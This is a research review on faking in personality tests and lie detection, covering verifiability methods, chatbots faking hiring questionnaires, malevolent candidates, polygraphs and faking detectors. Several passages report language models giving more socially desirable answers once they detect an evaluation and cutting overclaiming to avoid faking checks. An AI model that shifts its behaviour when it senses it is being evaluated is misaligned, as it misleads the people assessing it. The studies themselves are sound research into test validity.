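*The Verifiability Approach*, a meta-analysis by Palena, Caso and colleagues, found an average gap of 0.42 standard deviations in checkable details between truthful and deceptive statements. According to Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, the gap is 0.80 with the information protocol. Another meta-analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), found an average gap of 0.49 across 28 comparisons. The gap was larger for alibis but smaller when people had an incentive to appear credible, which suggests the method would work less well on job applicants. A 2020 review found 13 published reports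 on the method, each co-authored by at least one of its three inventors.

Some tests have failed, especially with faked illness. One study of faked post-traumatic stress found essentially no gap (-0.03). *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* (Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci, 2026) describes another study, in which people faking symptoms responded to the warning by inventing checkable details and wrote longer statements than the truth-tellers did.

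The method did much better in Ribatti and colleagues' own experiment. They had 410 people write an email asking a doctor for a sick-leave certificate for COVID-19. Half reported having had the illness, and the other half, who said they hadn't, had to make up their story.

| | Checkable details | All details |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, no warning | 4.7 | 19.0 |
| Honest, with warning | 11.0 | 25.3 |
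| Pretending, no warning | 2.4 | 9.1 |
| Pretending, with warning | 2.3 | 14.9 |

The warning more than doubled the number of checkable details in honest emails. Pretenders also wrote more after the warning, but on average they added only details that nobody could check. However, the pretenders had nothing to gain by convincing anyone, so they had little reason to invent a test result or a visit to a pharmacy.

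### What a false detail costs

Honest people and liars can both easily name a colleague they say they had lunch with, but a liar risks being caught if somebody phones that colleague.

Suppose a successful lie is worth $500 to an applicant and getting caught costs her $2,000. If p is the chance that the employer checks a false detail and exposes it, inventing the detail pays on average when

500 × (1 - p) > 2,000 × p

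If money is her only concern, an applicant gains by inventing the detail whenever she expects the probability of being caught, p, to be below 0.2. The warning works only if applicants believe it, and an employer who never phones anyone can't expect them to believe it for long.

Honest people also need something checkable to report. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* gives the example of a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen during a burglary. She would do badly on this measure even if her story were true, because it is hard to check.

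### Judging only the amount of detail

Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, tested the much simpler rule of judging a statement only by how detailed it is. Across nine studies, people using the rule were right 59% to 79% of the time. The best result came from four interviewers who rated the detail in 44 live accounts from 0 to 10 and judged those scoring six or more to be truthful. They correctly identified 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars.

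One study found that the rule still worked when the judges knew they were looking for lies. None tested what happens when the speakers know the rule. The researchers warn that liars with more at stake may add detail to seem credible.

The blackboard experiment offers some indirect evidence. Even the lightly coached participants had been told that detail would help them, and truth-tellers still scored well above liars on reality monitoring, which mostly measures detail. But every participant received this advice, so the experiment can't show how much it helped the liars.

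Whether the rule would still work once liars know it depends on why they give less detail. If they can't invent it, learning the rule won't help them much. But they may be choosing to keep their stories short. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues describe an experiment in which liars and truth-tellers went on the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about its purpose. The interviewer asked only what they had done, so the liars could have answered truthfully, yet they still gave fewer details. They had plenty of material and seem to have held it back. Someone who learns that a short story looks suspicious can add more detail. Liars who do lack material can get it from a language model. Kleinberg and colleagues had a language model rewrite lies for human readers, and the detailedness rule did no better than chance on the rewritten versions.

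### Which personality cues cost more to fake?

These results suggest that a method can still work when people know its criteria if meeting them is harder or riskier for deceivers than for honest people, and the reward is big enough to make the effort worthwhile for honest people but not for deceivers. Checkable details can meet this condition if people expect checks. Most of the criteria-based tips don't, because inventing a detail such as a dropped game piece is only slightly harder than remembering one.

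Nobody seems to have tested personality cues in this way, but many would probably fail such a test. Once applicants know that longer words raise a conscientiousness score, a careless person with a large vocabulary can use them more easily than a careful person with a small one. Sitting in front of a bookshelf is about equally easy for everyone, and so is claiming never to miss a deadline if nobody asks for evidence.

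Talking more is a better cue, because it takes more effort for a shy person than for an outgoing one. But a shy person who badly wants a job can probably manage it for ten minutes, though keeping it up through a week of group exercises would be much harder.

An anxious applicant may also find it hard to sound calm, and learning that software checks for a shaky voice could make her voice shakier. Disclosure might then widen the gap between anxious and calm applicants. But the model could be detecting fear of the interview instead of a lasting trait.

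The closest match to the verifiability approach would be a record of past conduct that an employer can check. A conscientious applicant can easily name several projects she finished on time and the managers who saw her do it. A thief has no true alibi for the time of the theft, but a trait is a tendency over many occasions, so even a careless worker has probably finished something on time and can talk about that. Asking about the last three projects instead of the best one would give the careless worker less choice of what to describe.

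The employer would still have to phone the managers, because a model that scores only the transcript cannot distinguish a real manager from an invented one.

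## Does help from a language model make faking more effective?

On an ordinary personality questionnaire, a chatbot told to fake can outscore nearly all students told to do the same. But the average scores of real job applicants barely changed in the two years after ChatGPT came out. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, so we have to infer much of how a chatbot could affect a personality classifier's results.

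Someone who wants to fake needs to guess which profile the employer is looking for and then give answers that fit it, and people can fail at either step. In McGee and McGee's experiment, more intelligent students shifted their scores further towards what the job advertisement asked for, probably because they understood it better. An applicant who correctly guesses that an employer wants conscientious staff may still not know how a conscientious person would write a cover letter. A language model can help with both problems if the applicant pastes in the advertisement and the questions.

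### Guessing what the employer wants

In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models change their answers to suit a job without being told to fake. The test covered the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism (manipulating people for personal gain), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and lack of empathy). Seven models answered about 1,000 multiple-choice questions on each trait, and a model's score was the share of its answers that fitted the trait.

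The models first answered under a neutral instruction that their responses were private and nobody would judge them. They then answered the same questions as part of an assessment for a job. Most models gave fewer Machiavellian and narcissistic answers than before when a short description placed the job at a psychological treatment centre, and more when it described a senior post that involved decisions harmful to employees. The researchers had expected both changes.

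The models' scores moved much further when the instructions stated the goal. When told to project a ruthless profile for the senior post, most models raised their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores by over 70 percentage points. An applicant who tells a chatbot what to aim for may therefore get more help than one who only pastes in the advertisement. Stating the goal matters less for pleasant traits, because models already lean towards them. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) cites earlier work in which models shifted towards socially desirable answers once they detected an evaluation.

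A language model's guess about what a job requires can be plausible but wrong. The test vendor Thomas, in *The truth about AI and personality tests*, compared answers from AI with those of people working in ten roles. In every role, the employees matched the job's profile better on average than the AI did. Perhaps some of the profiles favour moderate scores, so a faker who aims for the highest scores overshoots. However, Thomas has an interest in showing that its test is hard to fake.

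### Chatbots against people

*Can a computer outfake a human?* (Phillips and Robie, 2023) reports one of the first tests of chatbots on personality questionnaires used in hiring. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper each took two questionnaires, one that people find fairly easy to fake and one they find harder. Most of the chatbots matched or beat students on the easier one, but most had more trouble with the harder one. GPT-4 did best, faking better on average than 99.6% of students on the easier questionnaire and 91.8% on the harder one. If the students' scores were normally distributed, GPT-4 was about 2.7 and 1.4 standard deviations above the students' average.

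The students were also trying to fake, according to the test publisher Hogrefe, which summarises the research in *Faking Personality Assessment*. The harder questionnaire was probably a forced-choice test, since Hogrefe reports that Phillips and Robie found this format more resistant to faking in both of their studies. The chatbots also tailored their answers less precisely when the researchers reset them before every item, which removed the earlier context. A chatbot can still recognise a flattering answer without that context, but it has less information for fitting the answer to a particular job.

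Phillips and Robie's second study, *Hacking the perfect score on high-stakes personality assessments with generative AI* (2024), used tests of integrity and conscientiousness. It involved 655 business students, according to *Can Candidates Use AI to Cheat on Assessments, and Does It Matter?* (Akhtar, 2026), a guide from another test vendor. ChatGPT models again produced more favourable profiles than the students. But Hogrefe reports that the chatbots had trouble faking integrity, and that having to choose between whole phrases made faking harder for chatbots and people.

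In *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. ChatGPT showed some ability to manipulate the scores, but without coaching it did not consistently outperform the adults.

The researchers also included two checks for faking: an impression management scale, meant to detect claims that are too good to be true, and an overclaiming questionnaire, in which people say how familiar they are with things, some of which don't exist. Telling people or ChatGPT about these checks in a sentence or two of extra instruction made little difference to the impression management scores of either. It did reduce ChatGPT's overclaiming, and Hogrefe reports that afterwards there was no meaningful difference between ChatGPT and the people who were faking.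 The instruction therefore removed a sign that might have revealed the use of ChatGPT.

The comparison group may explain part of the change from the earlier results. Working adults have probably applied for more jobs than business students, and may know better what employers want. Hogrefe also suggests that the results depend on the trait and the setting.

None of these experiments tested applicants working with a chatbot. Running ChatGPT a hundred times on the same prompt shows how consistent it is, but applicants would write different prompts, and some would overrule its answers. Their results could be better or worse than the chatbot's own.

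The models are also old, and even GPT-4, the strongest of the four in 2023, is several generations behind the best models of late 2026. Today's models may do better on the harder formats, but greater capability doesn't always mean more faking. Okada and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from the same companies and found no consistent relationship between a model's size and how far its scores shifted.

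### Does forced choice stop a chatbot?

Okada and colleagues wrote descriptions of 50 imaginary people with known Big Five profiles. Each of nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families answered as each person twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression.

Each model answered the same 60 statements in two formats. In one, it rated every statement from 1 to 7. In the other, it compared the statements in 30 pairs, indicating which one described the person better and by how much. The researchers had matched the statements in each pair for desirability, and the largest gap was 0.18 on a nine-point scale.

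Nine models and five traits gave 45 possible shifts towards a better impression. All 45 were statistically significant on the rating scales, but only four were on the matched pairs. When the models answered honestly, the matched pairs were somewhat worse at recovering the imaginary people's true profiles, though most of the correlations were still at least .50. This may be partly because the matched pairs gave 30 answers to score instead of 60.

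This is strong evidence that matched pairs can stop a model from making itself look good in general. But applicants usually want to look suited to a particular job. "I keep careful records" and "I make friends easily" may sound equally good, but someone applying to be an accountant can see which to choose. Matching statements on general desirability doesn't prevent this, and Okada and colleagues didn't mention a job in their instructions. Phillips and Robie's chatbots had job descriptions, which may be one reason GPT-4 still beat more than nine in ten students on the harder questionnaire.

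### Letting a chatbot write or edit the answers

A chatbot can only choose numbers or statements on a questionnaire, but it can change every word of a cover letter. The main argument that written text is hard to fake is that people can control what they say but not how they say it. Chatbots weaken this argument because an applicant who never thinks about adverbs or sentence length can ask one to rewrite the whole letter in the style of a careful, dependable person.

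Even light editing could change a score. A chatbot asked only to make an answer sound professional will probably use longer words and cut "OK" and "yes", and both changes would raise the conscientiousness score in Hickman and colleagues' models. Even if the applicant isn't trying to fake anything, a classifier trained on unedited answers could score her partly on the chatbot's style. In Pfründer and colleagues' study, simply rewording invented stories with a language model made about a third of them pass as true.

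Researchers could measure this effect on personality scores by having a chatbot correct the grammar or polish the style of honest answers from people with known traits, then scoring both versions. A higher average score for the edited answers would show that polish raises scores. A lower correlation with the known traits would show that editing had removed information about the writer or added something irrelevant.

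In a recorded interview, a chatbot can supply the words, but the applicant still has to speak them. A script could fool a classifier that uses only the transcript. If the classifier also scores the voice and face, reading aloud might count against the applicant, for example by making her speech flatter. But Zhang and colleagues found that words carry most of the information in these models, so a good script would still influence much of the score.

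An unedited script may not help much, though, because a chatbot that knows nothing about the applicant has to write in generalities or invent examples. An applicant who supplies her own examples might do better.

A chatbot can also coach applicants beforehand, so that they need no help during the assessment. In *ChatGPT Helps Students Feign ADHD*, Fuermaier and Niesten collected questions from 22 students and used ChatGPT's answers to write a short information sheet on faking attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in a clinical assessment. They then tested the sheet in an experiment with 110 participants and found that it helped them fake the disorder. A clinical assessment isn't a personality classifier, but a short training session also made the difference between beating the polygraph and only trying to. Applicants who once needed an expert for such training can now get at least some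 of it from a chatbot.

### When everyone uses the same tool

Shared tools could, in theory, make faking less harmful, because a chatbot that gave every applicant the same boost would leave the ranking unchanged.

A chatbot may make an applicant's answers less distinctive. Text that chatbots write from scratch tends to express a narrower range of personalities than text written by people. Chatbots also tend to improve weak cover letters more than strong ones, so the letters recruiters compare differ less in quality.

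Making applicants' scores more alike does not by itself lower the scores' correlation with a trait. In the earlier example, the text score had a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.30 with the trait. If editing moved everyone's score exactly halfway towards the chatbot's typical score, every difference between applicants would be halved but their order would stay the same, so the correlation would still be 0.30.

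The trouble is that editing also adds differences of its own. Two applicants may use different chatbots or prompts, or simply get different drafts by chance. If this adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation becomes

r = (0.5 × 0.30) / √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.21

If the chatbot writes nearly everything, so that only a tenth of the original differences survive, the correlation is

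r = (0.1 × 0.30) / √(0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.06

By that point, the employer is mostly ranking prompts and luck.

The result is different if only some applicants use a chatbot. Suppose 50 out of 100 do, for reasons unrelated to the trait, and all get the same score, two standard deviations above the old average. Only about one of the other 50 would score higher. Chatbot users then fill almost all of the top half of the list, so an honest applicant has little chance of being hired, however conscientious she is. The correlation across all 100 applicants falls from 0.30 to about 0.12.

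Real scores would vary more than this. But an employer who sees a cluster of very similar high scores should be wary of choosing among those applicants on small differences.

### How many applicants use one?

Surveys and vendors' counts give very different estimates of how many applicants use AI. Hogrefe cites surveys of intentions, in which between 29% and 38% of respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI to help complete recruitment assessments. *Candidate Generative AI Use in Pre‐Hire Employment Assessments* (2026) asked 5,675 real applicants in late 2024 about their actual use. Fewer than 3% reported using generative AI, and up to 19% reported using it in combination with other resources, such as search engines. Reported use was higher in a second sample a year later.

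Glider AI cites a count by another company, Fabric, which flagged 38.5% of candidates for AI-assisted cheating in 19,368 interviews between July 2025 and January 2026. Fabric may have flagged some innocent candidates and missed some who cheated. Applicants also have a reason not to admit to using AI. The true rate could therefore be well above the self-reports or well below Fabric's count, and it probably differs between questionnaires and interviews.

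If many applicants were using chatbots successfully, average scores should have risen. Dabdoub and Pool, in *Testing After ChatGPT*, looked for such a rise on two cognitive tests and one personality test. Akhtar reports that they used scores from over a million applicants in the 27 months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The changes were close to zero and inconsistent in direction. Younger applicants, who use chatbots more, showed no meaningful gains either.

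This is good evidence against widespread, successful cheating on those tests up to early 2025. According to Akhtar, Dabdoub and Pool's explanation is that copying questions into a chatbot took a lot of effort, because the personality test showed items one at a time and one of the cognitive tests had a time limit. An AI agent that can read the screen and fill in the answers would remove most of that effort.

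Chatbot users can also be overrepresented among the highest scorers even when the average score barely changes. Suppose 3% of applicants use a chatbot and each gains one standard deviation. The average rises by only 0.03 standard deviations, too little for an employer to notice. But if the employer hires the top 5% and scores are otherwise bell-shaped, chatbot users get about 14% of the jobs, nearly five times their share of the applicants.

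In the survey of real applicants, people who reported using AI did not systematically get better or worse scores for job fit. This is somewhat reassuring, but applicants chose whether to use AI. If weaker applicants were more likely to use it, it could have raised their scores only to the average, and the comparison would miss the benefit. An experiment that randomly assigned access to a chatbot would avoid this problem.

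## Are the people a screen is meant to catch the best at hiding?

An employer looking for outgoing salespeople can tolerate some faking, but faking matters more in a screen meant to keep cruel or dishonest people out of powerful jobs. If those people fake better than everyone else, the screen will let through the people it is meant to stop.

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, apply this argument to heads of government and chief executives. They call people "malevolent" if they have very high levels of at least some of the Dark Tetrad traits (the Dark Triad plus sadism). Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They argue that such people often seek power and sometimes get it. They also argue that most tests of these traits are interviews or questionnaires, in which a clever person can lie. They therefore call for measures that people can't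 easily game, which they describe as "manipulation-proof".

They add that psychologists mostly study malevolent people who are also impulsive, because these people tend to end up in prison or in treatment, where researchers can find them. Research mostly misses malevolent people with good self-control, who rarely end up in either place and have good reason to seem kind. Many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries.

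Malevolent people may be more willing than others to fake, better at it, or both. Either difference would weaken a screen, but the evidence for the two is very different.

### How fakers fill the top of a list

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and their honest scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A random 200 of them fake, and each gains one standard deviation. If Z is a random draw from the bell curve, the cutoff c that fills the 100 places satisfies

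800 × P(Z > c) + 200 × P(Z > c - 1) = 100

The cutoff score is about 1.59. Only 5.6% of the 800 honest applicants score above that, so they get 45 of the 100 places. A faker needs an honest score of only 0.59 to pass, and 28% of the 200 fakers score above that. The fakers therefore get the other 55 places, although they are only one-fifth of the applicants.

The stricter the cutoff, the larger the fakers' share.

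| Places | Cutoff | Honest applicants who pass | Fakers who pass | Fakers' share of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.18 | 43% | 79% | 32% |
| 100 | 1.59 | 5.6% | 28% | 55% |
| 10 | 2.77 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 77% |

A bell curve thins out increasingly fast towards its end, so very few people reach an extreme score honestly, and a boost of one standard deviation makes more difference there. Near a score x, there are 0.25 × e^(x - 0.5) fakers for every honest applicant. That is about one faker for every seven honest applicants at a score of 0, and more than two for every one at 2.77. The high end is relevant to presidents and chief executives because they are chosen from the top of very long lists of candidates.

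The example so far assumes that fakers are no worse than anyone else. Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants are dishonest people the employer wants to avoid, and the test measures something unrelated to honesty, such as extraversion. If they fake as often and as well as others, 20 of them fake, and dishonest people get about 10 of the 100 places, which matches their share of the applicants. If they are only more willing to fake, so that 60 of them do and the total number of fakers is still 200, they get about 19 places. If they are only more skilled at faking, so that 20 of them fake but gain 1.5 standard deviations instead of one, they get about 13.

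Other numbers could reverse the order, but the example shows that a screen can fail just because dishonest people try to fake more often than honest people, even if they are no better at it.

### What makes someone good at faking?

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever*, Geiger, Bärwaldt and Wilhelm (2021) define faking ability as how closely a person's faked answers match the profile they are aiming for, which differs from how much their answers change. Someone trying to look like a good accountant who strongly agrees with every flattering statement changes their answers a lot, but may end up with a profile closer to a salesman's.

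Part of this ability is working out what a test is meant to measure, which psychologists call the ability to identify criteria. Researchers usually measure it after an interview by showing people the questions again and asking what each one was meant to assess. An applicant who realises that a question about an argument with a colleague is about agreeableness can choose a story that makes them seem agreeable.

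Geiger and colleagues had 134 adults complete a work-style questionnaire as if applying to be a security guard, an insurance clerk and a software developer. The researchers scored each attempt by how well the answers correlated with an ideal profile based on expert ratings of the job. Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018) had developed this approach for *The "g" in Faking*. Participants also faked depression, and then a disorder involving physical symptoms, on a health questionnaire. They lost points if their answers also suggested an illness they weren't meant to be faking.

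People who were good at one kind of faking tended to be good at the others. Faking ability correlated .54 with working memory, which the researchers used as a stand-in for general intelligence, and .58 with skill at recognising emotions in faces. It also correlated .44 with the ability to fake or exaggerate an expression of pain, but not at all with the ability to hide one. These estimates exclude measurement error, so the raw test scores would correlate less strongly. When the researchers controlled for working memory, the correlation with recognising emotions fell to .28.

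The "bad" in the title refers to faking illness, not to bad people, and the main analysis covers no dark traits. But the results suggest that cleverer people are better at faking their answers to a questionnaire. If malevolent people are no cleverer than others on average, they won't be better fakers as a group, but the cleverest among them will be. The screen would then catch the less capable ones and miss those who could do the most harm with power.

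Psychiatrists and psychologists have long disagreed about whether psychopathic people are unusually intelligent. In *The Efficacy of Detecting Deception in Psychopaths Using a Polygraph*, Stern and Krapohl (2004) report that the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley often found superior intelligence in his patients. The psychologist Robert Meyer objected that these patients were an unusual group, and that people with antisocial personalities score below average overall.

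### Do habitual performers fake differently?

Some people adjust their behaviour to suit the situation, a trait psychologists call self-monitoring. Others score high on impression management scales by claiming implausible virtues, such as never swearing. Either trait might be a sign that someone is practised at faking.

Röhner, Thoss and Uziel (2023), in *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring*, looked for signs of these two traits in faked answers. They reanalysed data from 260 people, nearly all students, who had honestly completed a 12-item extraversion questionnaire and scales measuring both traits. Two days later, 86 of them faked high extraversion to get an attractive job, 88 faked low extraversion to avoid an unattractive one, and the rest answered honestly again.

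The fakers moved their scores easily without being told how. On a scale from 0 to 48, the average rose from 27 to 41 in one faking group and fell from 29 to 9 in the other. The honest group's average stayed at 28.

The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict each faker's traits from how much each answer had changed. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in a trait that a model explains, which is negative if the model does worse than guessing the average for everyone. For impression management, three of the four results were negative and the other was .07. For self-monitoring, the results ranged from .04 to .32. The most revealing item was about liking action. High self-monitors changed their answer to it more than other fakers did when faking low extraversion, and less when faking high extraversion.

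Practised self-presenters may fake somewhat differently, but the evidence is weak because each test set contained only 18 people. The models also needed everyone's honest answers for comparison, which an employer wouldn't have. And because the researchers told people to fake, the study can't show who would choose to fake.

### Do people with dark traits fake questionnaires better?

According to *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits*, critics of psychopathy questionnaires argue that psychopathic offenders facing a sentencing or parole decision have both the incentive and the capacity to distort their answers. But *The Relation Between Self-Reported Psychopathic Traits and Distorted Response Styles* (Ray, Hall and colleagues, 2013), a meta-analysis of 45 studies, found that people who reported more psychopathic traits scored slightly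 lower on scales of faking good (r = -.11) and higher on scales of faking bad, or exaggerating problems (r = .27).

Successful concealers would help produce the first result, so it is less reassuring than it seems. Someone who hides every psychopathic trait gets a low psychopathy score and probably a high score for faking good, which makes the correlation more negative. In *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples*, half of the people below the cutoff for psychopathy gave highly socially desirable answers, compared with 12% of those above it. Some of these low scorers may have been decent people answering honestly, and others may have been lying.

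*The inverse relation between psychopathy and faking good* (2014) favours the explanation that people high in psychopathy score low on these scales because of their actual personalities. Röhner and colleagues' review of earlier research offers some support, concluding that impression management scales partly measure real qualities such as conscientiousness and self-control. Ray and colleagues also cite a study in which people's reports of their own psychopathic traits agreed considerably with reports from people who knew them. But people may be frank about these traits when nothing depends on the answer and still hide them from an employer.

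Ray and colleagues' correlations were also stronger for the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy than for psychopathy overall. Althaus and Baumann worry more about the other side, which includes manipulativeness and a lack of guilt, and especially about people who have those traits but aren't impulsive.

A better test measures psychopathy while people have no reason to hide it, then asks them to fake. *Psychopathic traits and experimentally induced deception in self-report assessment* (Book, Holden and colleagues, 2006) did this with 201 students. Those who faked good without being caught had higher psychopathy scores than those who were caught. Students who faked bad showed no such difference. Since everyone had the same instructions, the first result suggests skill more than motive. But a student might also escape detection by hardly changing any answers, so going undetected doesn't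 necessarily mean faking well.

MacNeil (2008), in *The Dark Triad and Faking Ability on Self-Report Personality Inventories*, got less consistent results in three studies.

| Participants | Task | Who faked good more successfully? |
|---|---|---|
| 84 male prisoners | Questionnaires | People who planned less and people who coped worse with stress |
| 166 students | Questionnaires | People higher in Machiavellianism (on two of three measures of success) and psychopathy (on one of three) |
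| 32 students, judged by 134 others | Videotaped self-presentation | People high in psychopathy or narcissism, but not those high in Machiavellianism |

Of the traits in the prison study, poor planning is typical of psychopathy, but coping badly with stress is the opposite of what psychologists expect from a psychopathic person. Machiavellian students did relatively well on questionnaires but were less believable on video than the comparison group. The video study divided 32 people into four groups, so a few good or bad performers could have determined the result. None of the traits predicted success at faking bad in the students' questionnaires.

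Together, these experiments suggest that people with dark traits have at most a modest advantage, and only in faking good. The evidence on motive is more consistent. Ray and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with higher psychopathy scores were more willing to fake mental illness and more confident of succeeding, but no more successful. Research on job interviews has also linked faking to low honesty-humility. A vendor who wants to know whether a screen will fail therefore has at least as much reason to worry about who tries to fake as about who is good at it.

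### Psychopathic prisoners and the polygraph

A polygraph examiner compares a person's reactions to different questions, so someone who reacts weakly to everything doesn't automatically look innocent. This is a reason to doubt that psychopaths can beat the test because lying doesn't frighten them, as many people believe.

Raskin (1975), in *Psychopathy and Detection of Deception in a Prison Population*, reports an experiment that he and the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1978. They tested 48 prisoners in British Columbia, half of them diagnosed as psychopaths from their prison files. Half of each group took $20 from a drawer, and everyone then denied taking it. Anyone who passed the polygraph won $20, nearly a month's prison pay.

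| | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopaths | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Other prisoners | 19 | 1 | 4 |

In both errors, an innocent man failed. The examiner caught all 12 guilty psychopaths, but with so few men tested, the true pass rate for such men could still be as high as about 20%.

The psychologist David Lykken objected that the theft was a game with a prize. He argued that psychopaths enjoy games and that the experiment involved none of the fear a real suspect feels. Because psychopaths are less prone to that fear, he expected them to produce more inconclusive results in real cases.

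Patrick (1987), in *The validity of lie detection with criminal psychopaths*, tried to answer this criticism by testing another 48 prisoners. He and William Iacono published the study in 1989. According to Stern and Krapohl, the men were told that everyone would lose a $20 bonus if more than ten of them failed, and that the other prisoners would find out who was responsible. Everyone actually got the money. The examiners again caught guilty psychopaths as easily as other guilty men. Leaving out inconclusive results, they correctly identified 87% of the guilty but only 56% of the innocent. A test that almost half of innocent men fail will also catch many guilty men, whether or not they are psychopaths.

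Stern and Krapohl, who worked at the US Defense Department's polygraph institute, conclude from the research that the undetectable psychopath is a myth. One of the four studies they rely on appears to be Raskin's experiment counted a second time. Another, by Hammond in 1980, tested 62 men outside prison, including 21 psychopaths. Its reported accuracy of 93% excludes 35 inconclusive results, more than half of the total.

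Still, the two prison experiments are reasonable evidence that psychopathy alone doesn't help people beat a polygraph. They fit the wider finding that untrained people rarely beat it, whatever their motive. They don't show how a psychopath would do after training. The participants were also men who had already been caught, so they may differ from the careful, strategic people Althaus and Baumann worry about.

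The prisoners were trying to control bodily reactions, which charm doesn't affect. Raskin suggests that any psychopaths who have beaten the polygraph probably deceived the examiner instead of the machine. An automated interview is more vulnerable to charm, because it scores the words, tone and expressions that a charming person uses well. Despite its weaknesses, MacNeil's video study is therefore closer to a personality classifier than the polygraph experiments are.

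### Could a measure be hard to manipulate?

Althaus and Baumann discuss several possibilities, including asking former colleagues and associates, who have seen the person over years instead of minutes. These people may be harder to fool than a questionnaire, but a malevolent person could have charmed, bribed or threatened them.

Another approach is to hide what the test measures, which is also part of the appeal of personality classifiers. But after a brief look at the literature, Althaus and Baumann concluded that the few existing tests of this kind seemed to have low validity, so even if they are hard to game, they may not measure the trait well.

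They are more hopeful about brain measurements, which might show that someone feels pleasure or no distress on seeing others in pain, but they acknowledge that this would need a lot of scientific progress. Volunteers have already fooled a brain decoder by focusing on something else, although that decoder looked for memories, not emotions. Someone who felt nothing at the sight of an injured stranger might be able to imagine being injured themselves instead.

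Any classifier of dark traits also needs examples to learn from. Althaus and Baumann point out that a brain-based model trained on diagnosed psychopaths would learn from an unrepresentative group. Similarly, a model trained on prisoners' words might learn to recognise poor impulse control, which the most dangerous people don't have. Training on volunteers' questionnaires would avoid that problem, but few volunteers are likely to have extreme traits, and some may have lied.

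A model that reads years of social media posts can also be fooled, because an ambitious person can start shaping their posts early, delete old ones or hire someone to write new ones. A model's accuracy on posts written before anyone thought of scoring them is weak evidence of how accurately it would judge such a person.

Even a fairly accurate test would wrongly flag many people, because extreme malevolence is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and a test catches eight of them but also flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 58 people, about 50 of them wrongly. The two it misses may well be the best fakers. Althaus and Baumann also warn that governments could use such tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths.

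A later essay, *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence*, praises the proposal but reports little progress on it since. For now, the closest thing to what Althaus and Baumann want may be the vetting for a top-secret security clearance, in which investigators interview former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours. This vetting is slow and intrusive, but candidates for very powerful positions may accept it. It probably works best early in a career, before the people who know the candidate have reason to fear reprisals for speaking.

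## Can faking be detected, or the classifier made harder to fool?

Interviewing a candidate's former spouses and neighbours costs too much for most jobs, so employers need cheaper defences against faking. They can train a second model to detect fakers, or change the personality classifier so that people gain less by faking.

Models can often distinguish people told to fake from people answering honestly. In *Lying on the Dissection Table*, Röhner, Thoss and Schütz (2022) reanalysed seven datasets with 1,039 participants, nearly all students. Everyone first answered a questionnaire honestly and took an Implicit Association Test, which infers a trait from how quickly people sort words. The researchers then randomly assigned them to fake high scores, fake low scores or answer honestly again. The traits measured were extraversion, conscientiousness, self-esteem and enjoyment of thinking.

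The researchers tried three kinds of classifier. Logistic regression, the simplest, did about as well as a random forest and better than XGBoost (both combine many decision trees). Detection ranged from chance level to nearly perfect. It was worst when people tried to look conscientious on the reaction-time test without any advice. The classifier detected 44% of them, and only 45% of the people it flagged were fakers. Detection was best when people knew how to fake low self-esteem on the same kind of test. The classifier detected at least 97% of them, with almost no false alarms.

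Fakers who aimed for low scores were much easier to detect than those who aimed for high scores, as most job applicants do. Among people with no advice or practice, faking was also harder to detect for conscientiousness than for extraversion. People who had learned how to fake were somewhat easier to detect than those who hadn't, probably because those who had learned all faked in similar ways. But they had learned only how to fake the test. The researchers trained the detectors later, on existing data, so nobody could have tried to evade them.

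Faking in an interview seems harder to detect. In *Predicting faking in interviews with automated text analysis and personality*, Holtrop, Van Breda and colleagues (2019) interviewed 140 Australian students who were behaving like job applicants, then asked them how much they had faked. The words in the transcripts explained 17% of the variation in the verbal faking they admitted to. That figure may be too high, because ten cues unrelated to faking would explain about 7% by chance in a sample of this size. Faking was associated mainly with positive and emotional words, which people who are sincerely enthusiastic also use. Holtrop and colleagues concluded that such software was unlikely to detect fakers accurately, even though their participants had only tried to behave like applicants, not to fool a text analyser.

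The label is also weak, because a model trained on people's admissions learns to recognise those who admit to faking. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* has the same problem, since it measures deceptive tactics by what applicants reported about themselves.

### Response times and mouse movements

Other detectors look for hesitation in mouse movements. *Use of mouse-tracking software to detect faking-good behavior on personality questionnaires* explains that software can record the cursor's position 60 to 75 times a second. In theory, a faker starts moving the cursor towards the honest answer and then changes course.

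In *Detecting faking-good response style in personality questionnaires with four choice alternatives*, Monaro, Mazza and colleagues (2021) tested this on 120 young adults in Rome. Participants answered 22 items from two scales that psychologists use to catch overly flattering self-descriptions, once honestly and once as if applying for a job they wanted. The instructions warned them that the questionnaire contained features designed to detect faking and told them to avoid detection, but didn't mention the mouse.

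| What the models used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scores on both scales plus mouse movements | 85% to 87% |
| Score on one scale only | 80% to 84% |
| Timing and movement, first scale | 76% to 83% |
| Timing and movement, second scale | 55% to 57% |

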